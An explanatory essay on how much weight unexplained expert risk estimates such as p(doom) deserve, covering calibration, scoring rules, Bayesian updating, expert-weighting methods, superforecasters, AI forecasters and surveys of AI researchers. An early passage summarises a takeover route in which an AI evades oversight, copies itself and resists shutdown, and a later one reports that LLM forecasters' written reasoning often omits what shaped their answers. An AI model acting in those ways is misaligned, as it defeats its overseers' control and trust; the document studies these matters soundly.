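# How much weight unexplained expert risk estimates deserve compared with mechanistic arguments

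## What is an unexplained risk estimate, and why is its weight disputed?

An unexplained risk estimate, or bare estimate, is a probability of some harm that a person states without giving the evidence, model or reasoning behind it. People make such estimates about wars, pandemics and financial crashes, but the best-known current examples are researchers' and executives' estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, usually called "p(doom)". A mechanistic argument is a case that a harm is likely or unlikely, based on stated causes and how they work. Forecasting researchers, philosophers and policy analysts disagree about how much a bare estimate should change a listener's view, and whether it should count at all alongside a mechanistic argument.

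In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that AI might kill every human. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" in a post quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He also said that current risks are low and that the later danger depends on a lack of proper safeguards, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). The press repeated the figure without explaining how he had reached it.

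That same week, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described some of the routes that worry researchers. The article also charts experts' odds of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 for broad categories, such as 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, but the routes can be described without numbers. In a rough combination of these routes, an AI system helps build stronger versions of itself before people can understand them. The resulting system has aims that differ from human ones, evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. It then cripples infrastructure or helps someone get a biological weapon.

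A critic can attack any link in that chain, but nobody can tell from it whether the danger is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Hubinger's figure provides a probability, but no reasoning for a critic to examine. Hubinger did name an event and a deadline, but bare estimates often don't specify the event. Scribner notes that some people who state a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

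### Degrees of belief

For a die, a probability can stand for a long-run frequency. Extinction can happen once at most, so "10%" here measures a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is. Betting gives the idea some content. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% regards 10 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. (Nobody could collect on an extinction ticket, so the bet only fixes the meaning.)

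There is a decent case for stating such numbers even in near-ignorance. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of Tanzania's population. Most people don't know the figure, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so a guess conveys more than "I don't know" would. But while common sense can narrow a country's population to within perhaps five orders of magnitude, it can't do the same for the probability of a rare catastrophe. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

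The friend lacks a sensible prior, which is the probability a person assigns before considering the evidence. Suppose two people see the same evidence, and it is ten times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten. Someone who began at 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1 to 999) should end near 1%, and someone who began at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should end near 53%. Their final numbers differ only because their priors did. So when an expert states only the final number, the listener cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence, which may be worth adopting, and how much reflects a prior that the listener has no reason to share. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, suspects that AI extinction figures consist mostly of priors and judgement.

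### Grading a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Forecasting researchers therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas that grade each probability once the outcome is known.

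The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on a wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on a dry one, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 on the wet day and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 on the dry one, and higher is better. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad, but later forecasts can still improve their average. Their logarithmic score is minus infinity, so their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

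Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this guarantee assumes the forecaster has a single probability in mind. Someone with a wide spread of candidate values does best by reporting the mean of those values, and a few high values can pull the mean well above the median, which may be nearer to what people intend by "what I believe".

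All these methods need known outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock graded expert predictions by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford notes that this approach is "not wholly satisfactory" for predictions of human extinction.

### Grades of explanation

Explanation comes in degrees, and people often talk past one another by treating it as either present or absent. At the lowest degree, a forecaster gives only a number. A forecaster explains slightly more by naming a reference class, the set of past cases in which the event's frequency serves as the estimate for the new case. For example, an insurer prices a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and narrows the class by age or type of car. A listener can then object to the choice of class, or to applying it to a case too unlike its members.

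Extrapolating too far can make an estimate unreliable even when it starts from a very good reference class. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a power law, a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. titotal extended this pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but told readers not to take the number very seriously. The trend holds across death tolls that span about a factor of a thousand, and the extrapolation extends it by another factor of ten million. A very slight downward bend in the trend would cut the estimate a thousandfold or more. The estimate is therefore nearly worthless as a forecast, even though it uses a large data set and anyone can repeat the derivation.

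A general argument predicts an outcome without tracing a path to it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Part of the case for AI risk is similar: a system far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, would probably get its way somehow. Unlike an unexplained estimate, such an argument has premises that people can dispute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to dispute one of them, arguing that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he classes his objections from that time as "layer-1" arguments, the kind that come to mind first and to which the other side has long had a reply. There may be a further reply to that, and so on through higher layers.

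A threat model goes further and sets out, step by step, who or what causes the harm and how. In its most explicit form, every step has a probability, conditional on the steps before it, and the forecast is the product of these probabilities. For an asteroid, the steps would be that one is on course for Earth, that people fail to deflect it, and that nobody survives the impact. The same method can be used for any outcome that requires several things to happen, such as winning an election. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. He counted six remaining stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate strong enough to get through the early ones has better than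 even odds in the later ones. Showing his reasoning did not make Silver's estimate right, but it let critics say where it went wrong.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. In their example, if two writers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster has basically three ways to persuade someone who doubts an estimate.

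Past frequencies are the most common basis for a risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say they work well for a coin toss, less well for car accidents, where the choice of data set might shift the answer by 20%, and less well still for geopolitical events. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet Tetlock points out that it also belongs among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which they consider the two most important questions.

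A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a thief on a particular night at exactly two-thirds because he knows the man is working through six busts of Napoleon in search of a jewel inside one of them. Real cases are seldom so neat, but asteroid impact comes close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and bring down world agriculture. The method works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have estimated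 when human-level AI might arrive from the number of computations a human brain performs, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions involved far shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates do not cover loss of control.

That leaves subjective judgement, and the most that can support it is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success on one kind of question carries over to another, since a good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about aliens. They also calculate that ordinary scoring would hardly ever expose a forecaster who habitually overstates tiny risks.

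The argument is strong against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but weaker as a reason to ignore the risk. The authors themselves say the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", so past cases may still be slightly informative. If neither frequencies nor theory can support 10%, they cannot support 0.01% either. The authors accept that people can in principle put probabilities on unique events, but they object that these particular probabilities lack justification.

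### The rival positions

Deference means moving one's own probability toward another person's because that person holds it. Its supporters can point out that patients act on a doctor's judgement without seeing its derivation, and that skilled people often know more than they can put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that people have a limited ability to explain their intuitive reasoning, and they call track records invaluable in geopolitics. Supporters argue that someone who has spent years with AI systems has noticed things that an outsider has not, and that their estimate summarises those observations, so a listener who rejects it for lack of an explanation loses information. Some would defer to domain experts for their knowledge, and others to superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within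 about a year. The two groups give very different probabilities of human extinction from AI.

Others won't update on an estimate at all unless it comes with a method or a mechanism. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that only reputation backs a famous researcher's p(doom), whereas rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of a plane crash on a century of safety data. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. An advantage of this position is that strangers can check an argument regardless of who makes it, which they can't do with a hunch. But a mechanism without a number can also mislead. In an example from titotal, Vladimir Putin might slip on a banana peel and die next year, which is very unlikely even though the mechanism is clear.

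Another approach is to ask, case by case, whether the person has seen relevant evidence, has had feedback on similar questions, and gains anything by giving the number. Harford points out that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as to inform. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successful predictions. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept deference where the conditions hold. They write that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at predicting them. Tetlock is now involved in a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to create such conditions for AI harms. In it, AI systems forecast losses on a rising scale, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Losses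 at the lower end of the scale may well occur, which would allow those forecasts to be scored, but as with the terrorism extrapolation, it is unclear whether accuracy there is good evidence of accuracy at the top.

### Belief, inquiry and public action

Much of the public dispute fails to separate what to believe, what to investigate and what a government may act on. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives a probability of 10% to 20% for human extinction through AI within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang was disputing whether anyone should believe the number, while Hinton's comparison shows only what would follow if they did. Hinton himself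 told CNN in August that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner recounts.

An expert's unexplained estimate can be a good reason to investigate a risk, even if it is a wild guess. Gowers knew that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, but he did not know how worried he ought to be. Instead of adopting their figures, he began to read and joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Even a small risk can justify that kind of decision. Gowers reckons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, the calculation requires only that the risk be at least that large to begin with. However, a number alone doesn't show what to investigate. Harford retells the story of a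 mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they had not considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and it has none to pass on if the forecaster gave none. They do not object to extinction forecasting as an academic activity, and they think it may help companies and other private decision makers.

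## When does a judgement without reasons deserve trust?

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that an infant has a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turn positive. When researchers asked a group of these nurses how, they could not say at first. The researchers then took them through particular cases and drew up a list of the cues they had used. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that ignored the nurses until they could give reasons would have missed good information about sick infants.

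Kahneman and Klein (2009) retell this case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, where they try to settle when to trust a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree, since Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman much of his studying its failures, but they ended up agreeing on most points.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

They explain skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. A chess master has stored roughly 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and sees a promising move without working through the alternatives. Commanders of fire crews usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems to work. A small child can recognise a dog without being able to say how. In each case the person relies on real cues, even though they can't list them.

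An unexplained judgement can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders generally meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class. A fire commander facing a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage fails the second, since nobody has fought enough such fires to learn from them.

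Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, one physician often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His record looked excellent because he was spreading the disease himself.

The conditions apply to tasks more than to people. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. Astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges did, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters do better on rain than on hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.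 AI researchers probably have it too. They find out fairly soon whether a change to a model's training did what they expected, so their hunches about the next model's behaviour may deserve a lot of trust, but none of them has had feedback on a prediction of extinction.

An expert's own confidence is not enough to justify trust either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he had come to know each of them. He continued to feel certain even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

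Sometimes the part of a judgement that an expert can't explain is just noise. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then fitted a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases the formulas nearly always beat the clinicians they imitated, so whatever the clinicians added to their own rules made them less accurate. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to people judging the same case differently on different days. Some experts do know more than they can say on some tasks, and the way to find out which is to compare their judgements with outcomes.

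### How far a report of 20% should move a listener

Suppose a listener gives some catastrophe a 1% chance, and an expert then estimates 20% without giving reasons. That estimate is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely the expert was to give it if they had real information than if they didn't.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is informed, meaning that the expert started from the same 1% probability as the listener, has since seen more evidence, and is calibrated. Before hearing the report, the listener must expect an informed expert's reports to average 1%, because expecting a higher average would already be a reason to hold a higher probability. An informed expert can therefore report 20% or more at most 5% of the time. Doing so more often would push the average above 0.05 × 20% = 1%, even if every other report were zero.

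The alternative is an uninformed alarmist who says 20% half the time, whatever the facts. When the listener hears "20%", the chance that the expert is informed becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the expert is informed, the listener should adopt the 20%, and otherwise stay at 1%. Weighting the two by the 9% chance that the expert is informed gives 0.09 × 20% + 0.91 × 1% ≈ 2.7%. The report has nearly tripled the listener's probability, but it has lowered the expert's credibility even more. Different starting assumptions give quite different answers.

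| Listener's prior | Chance the expert is informed, before the report | How often an uninformed expert says 20% | Chance the expert is informed, after the report | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 91% | 18% |
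| 1% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 10.5% |

The first four rows show why the same announcement persuades some people and not others. Someone who already puts the risk at 10% will think a report of 20% is roughly what an informed person might well say, while someone at 0.1% will think it sounds like what an alarmist would say. Both are reasoning correctly, even though their final estimates differ by a factor of fifty.

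The last row keeps the even odds that the expert knows anything and changes only how likely an uninformed version of this expert would be to say 20%. An estimate like this deserves much more weight when it comes from someone who seldom gives such estimates.

These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that an informed expert says "20%" as often as is arithmetically possible. If an informed expert would give that answer only 1% of the time, the listener in the second row ends at 1.4%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. An informed expert would say "zero" up to 95% of the time, and an uninformed expert would say it half the time. If the expert in the second row had said "zero", the listener should have dropped from 1% to about 0.3%.

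This reasoning depends most on the assumption that the expert and the listener started from the same prior. If the expert started at 10%, evidence that multiplies the odds by only 2.25 would take them to 20%, but it would take the listener from 1% to just 2.2%. A sentence from the expert about their prior could therefore be more useful than the estimate itself.

### Political experts and superforecasters

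The best-known test of experts on a task that fails the conditions is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated specialists did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on accidents that nobody can foresee. That seems a little too strong. The specialists may instead have failed because none of them had practised forecasting in a way that builds skill.

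Tetlock's next project gave people that practice, although on shorter questions. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. If their scores had been luck, the scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but the superforecasters mostly stayed in the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, spent longer on each question and revised their answers more. A statistical model built from such traits and working conditions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounts for about 40% of the differences in accuracy between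 people. Since the project moved its best forecasters into better teams, the teams may explain some of their continued success. Even so, the record is hard to explain as luck, and a superforecaster's unexplained estimate on a question that resolves within a year deserves real weight.

The evidence that such generalists beat specialists is much weaker than many people think. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are otherwise sceptical of all these forecasts, repeat the claim as an insight from past research. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for every study that compared the two groups and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

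The popular version of the claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. It comes from a leak to a newspaper columnist and a study that compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence services. The most accurate method in that study was a formula that combined recent forecasts from selected participants, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. The researchers picked it after the fact from about twenty methods, though several others came within 2%. When Leech and Yagudin compared like with like, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. None of the methods used superforecasters alone. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project,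 confirms in *comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

It is also unclear whether the analysts were experts on the questions they were forecasting. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for government, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. So the study can't be used to decide whether to prefer a generalist's estimate to a specialist's. Leech and Yagudin themselves gave a 40% probability to the suggestion that specialist knowledge helps considerably in complex fields such as machine learning, and that it might be better to look for good forecasters among the specialists.

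### Testing experts on their own field

Engineers and risk analysts have been doing something like that since the late 1980s, using a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke devised. Before an expert answers the questions that matter, an analyst asks about a dozen test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. One panel on food-borne illness had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' best guesses was 533.)

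For each question, the expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions. The expert's accuracy score is the probability, calculated with a statistical test, that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be calibrated by being vague. The expert's weight in the panel is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off, and experts don't have to give reasons at any stage.

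*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports on 49 such studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the conventional 5% level. All the experts had credentials and the organisers had vetted them, so this result is a strong reason not to defer to credentials alone.

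The differences between experts also seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel to imaginary experts, a thousand times over. If scores were down to luck, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, but 20 did.

In an older set of 45 comparisons, weighting experts by their answers to test questions beat weighting them equally 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and judged them by Cooke's own formula. The newer work answers the first objection by setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and scoring them on the rest, and the weighted panels won in 42 of the 49 studies. The second objection still holds, because the score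 is still the product of accuracy and narrowness. The gain looks smaller when measured by distance from the true answer. Averaging the experts' best guesses typically gave 1.65 times the error of the weighted panels, and 1.46 times the error of panels that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, and the weights cut the error by only about a tenth.

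A dozen test questions is also a small sample. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. It also cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance-based weights. The questions often overlap, too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) notes that if the test asks about the same indicator in several regions, one surprise can make a good expert wrong about all of them. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test, which should reject 5% of calibrated experts, rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the three quarters who failed may therefore have been better calibrated than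 their scores suggested, although Calleo's corrections for individual experts depend on how one models the overlap.

With those reservations, trusting expert estimates without reasons can work where someone can write good test questions. Governments have relied on Cooke's method during volcanic eruptions, and climate scientists have used it to estimate the melting of ice sheets. It works best when the test questions resemble the target question, and nobody knows which test questions would do so for AI catastrophe.

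### AI forecasters

The newest experts without reasons are machines. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets its ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The last two gaps are too close to call, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. On another benchmark several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Its human figures date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, drops a view from the year before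 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. (de Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

Judged by track records, then, an AI system's bare number on next year's elections deserves about as much weight as a top human's. These systems usually also give reasons in fluent prose, but the reasons don't always reflect what influenced the number, so good-looking reasons aren't enough to justify trusting it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They gave a small forecasting model a question with several news articles, then removed one article and ran it again. In 460 cases, the removal shifted the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on identical articles.

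The researchers also blocked reasoning in a larger model from the same family and forced it to answer immediately. This answer matched the model's usual one on 67% of questions, with nearly the same stated confidence, and reasoning at length added only about two percentage points of accuracy. But when they planted a fake article, the smaller model usually adopted its conclusion and openly cited it. It adopted the conclusion without citing the article on only 2.5% of questions. The written reasons therefore have some value, but they don't reliably show where the number came from. Both models are far smaller than the systems that match superforecasters, so the result may not carry over to those systems.

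People are similar in this respect. Klein's colleagues developed their interview methods because they did not expect experts to explain their own decisions accurately. In both cases, the scored record is better evidence than the explanation for the kinds of judgement the record covers.

It is hard to tell how far a good track record extends to other kinds of question. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking two AI systems whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. They gave estimates of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander then asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a project Alexander cares about. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the range of things such systems are good at. That may be right, since most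 of the questions on which they have been scored concern things like elections and wars in the coming year. But Alexander admits that someone who disliked the answer would say the same thing.

### Can a record expose someone who overstates tiny risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is useless for judging their estimates of extinction risk. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure that F outscores G would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's overestimation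 of small risks.

The arithmetic is correct for the case described. F and G differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%, and on these questions it averages 0.5%. When the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.005 on average. When it does happen, F's score is worse by about 0.5 on average, but this occurs on only 0.5% of these questions, so it reduces F's advantage by 0.0025 per rare-event question. F's net advantage is therefore about 0.0025 per rare-event question, or 0.000025 per question over the whole set.

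Detecting a gap of size d with 95% confidence takes about 2.7 × v/d² questions, where v is the variance of the random variation in scores. (2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that 95% confidence requires.) Narayanan and Kapoor put v at about 0.1, because some questions are close to coin flips and others are nearly certain, so anyone's score varies from question to question. For a gap of 0.000025, the formula gives 2.7 × 0.1/0.000025², or around 400 million questions, in line with their figure. The Brier gap is even smaller, about 0.0000003, and the same formula gives roughly two trillion.

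But the variance of 0.1 is there only because F and G are answering *different sets of questions*. Narayanan and Kapoor say so in setting up the example, and it makes an enormous difference. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then have identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and all the luck on those questions cancels. What remains is the variation in the difference between their scores. On a rare-event question its variance is about 0.0025, because there is a 0.5% chance of an event and the squared loss then averages about 0.5. Over the whole set, it is 0.000025. The formula now gives

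2.7 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000 questions.

With the Brier score, the total is about 81,000 questions. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, the other 99% of the questions drop out, and the totals fall to about 1,100 and 800. These smaller totals make sense because on 1,100 such questions G's forecasts imply eleven events, and only five or six happen.

An even simpler test can compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. Each gives their figure for 300 unrelated events. If none of the events happens, the chance of that was only 5% by the first forecaster's figures. If one does happen, that event favours the first forecaster over the second by about 10,000 to 1.

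Tournaments could therefore detect the habit, but most haven't been used to look for it because few include a thousand questions about rare events. The comparison with intelligence analysts used 139 questions of all kinds. AI forecasters make such a test much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for the forecast about colds and got it in five minutes. At that price, forecasts on a thousand rare-event questions would cost about $8,000, although somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes. Detecting a floor of 0.01% instead of 1% would take a hundred times as many questions.

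None of this removes Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill carries over to very different questions. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on a thousand rare bankruptcies, coups and bridge collapses and still know nothing about extinction. Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, supports this doubt. Analysts who use Cooke's method also take their test questions from the expert's own field because they don't expect skill to extend far beyond it.

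Some of what a track record shows may still apply to extinction forecasts. In the last row of the table above, the listener has no better evidence that the expert is informed, only evidence that the expert doesn't say "20%" lightly. That alone raises the answer from 2.7% to 10.5%. A long record of forecasting ordinary rare events is evidence of that kind of restraint. It would be better evidence if the forecaster also expected to be scored on the extinction question, since people may be less careful with numbers that nobody will ever check.

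## What do surveys of experts' AI risk estimates measure?

Journalists and campaigners often summarize expert opinion on AI risk with a single figure, 5%. It comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) took part. About half were asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

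These figures are dated. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also concedes there that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, so the survey doesn't show that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

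### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. One version counted the outcome only if its cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median for this version was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version, and the mean was 19.4%. Chance would produce a gap that large between the two means less than 1% of the time, and the medians were the same in 2022. Respondents probably gave the narrower event a higher number because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

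Nearly every respondent also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist, which should, if anything, raise the risk. But the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, little more than half the 16.2% from the direct question. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as merely "bad", which would explain part of the difference.

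Forecasts of timing varied even more. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks.

The most extreme wording effect comes from a study in which college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then estimated the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those to an ordinary percentage question. Grace doubts that this undermines the 5%, because a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers, if anything. This is a good reply to the worry about rounding, but it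 assumes that people had a number in mind before anyone asked, and the college graduates apparently did not.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to about 20,000 people individually, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paying respondents $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who took their first degree in Asia were among the groups that responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates than others, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

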